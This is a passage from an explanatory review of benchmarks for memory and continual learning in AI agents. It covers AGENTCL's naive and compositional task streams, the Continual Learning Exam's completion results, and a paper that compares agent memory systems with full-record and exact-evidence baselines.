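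*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls more directly what is worth remembering. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it to sort a log file. The naive streams don't guarantee this connection. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning, and the scores measure how much earlier experience improves later performance.

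Naive streams barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while compositional streams showed clearer differences in plasticity. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Repeating a stream didn't raise the top accuracies that Shu and colleagues report, which went from 66.7% on the first pass to 64.6% on the second for coding tasks, and from 90% to 89% for research tasks.

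The designer of the stream largely decides whether forgetting is a good strategy. An agent may lose nothing by forgetting everything on a naive stream, but on a compositional stream it can safely forget only what no later task will reuse, and it has to guess what that is. A second pass brings every task back once, so it penalises forgetting much as an equal average over all past tasks does.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses 120 sequences of five linked work assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles. The best of 17 systems completed 47.67% of the assignments. Giving agents feedback and another attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. An agent that forgot knowledge needed for a later assignment would probably do worse, but the completion rate alone doesn't measure how much memory contributed to an agent's success, because a strong model might complete many assignments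 without remembering the earlier ones.

Evaluators can learn more from a test by comparing the agent's memory system with alternatives. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compares memory systems with a model that sees the whole record and with one that receives exactly the relevant evidence. If an agent fails even with the right evidence, its reasoning is at fault rather than its memory. The paper also tests simple rules, such as always trusting the most recent value, which amounts to forgetting every older value, useful or not. If that rule scores as well as a memory system that chooses what to forget, the test provides no evidence that the system chooses well.
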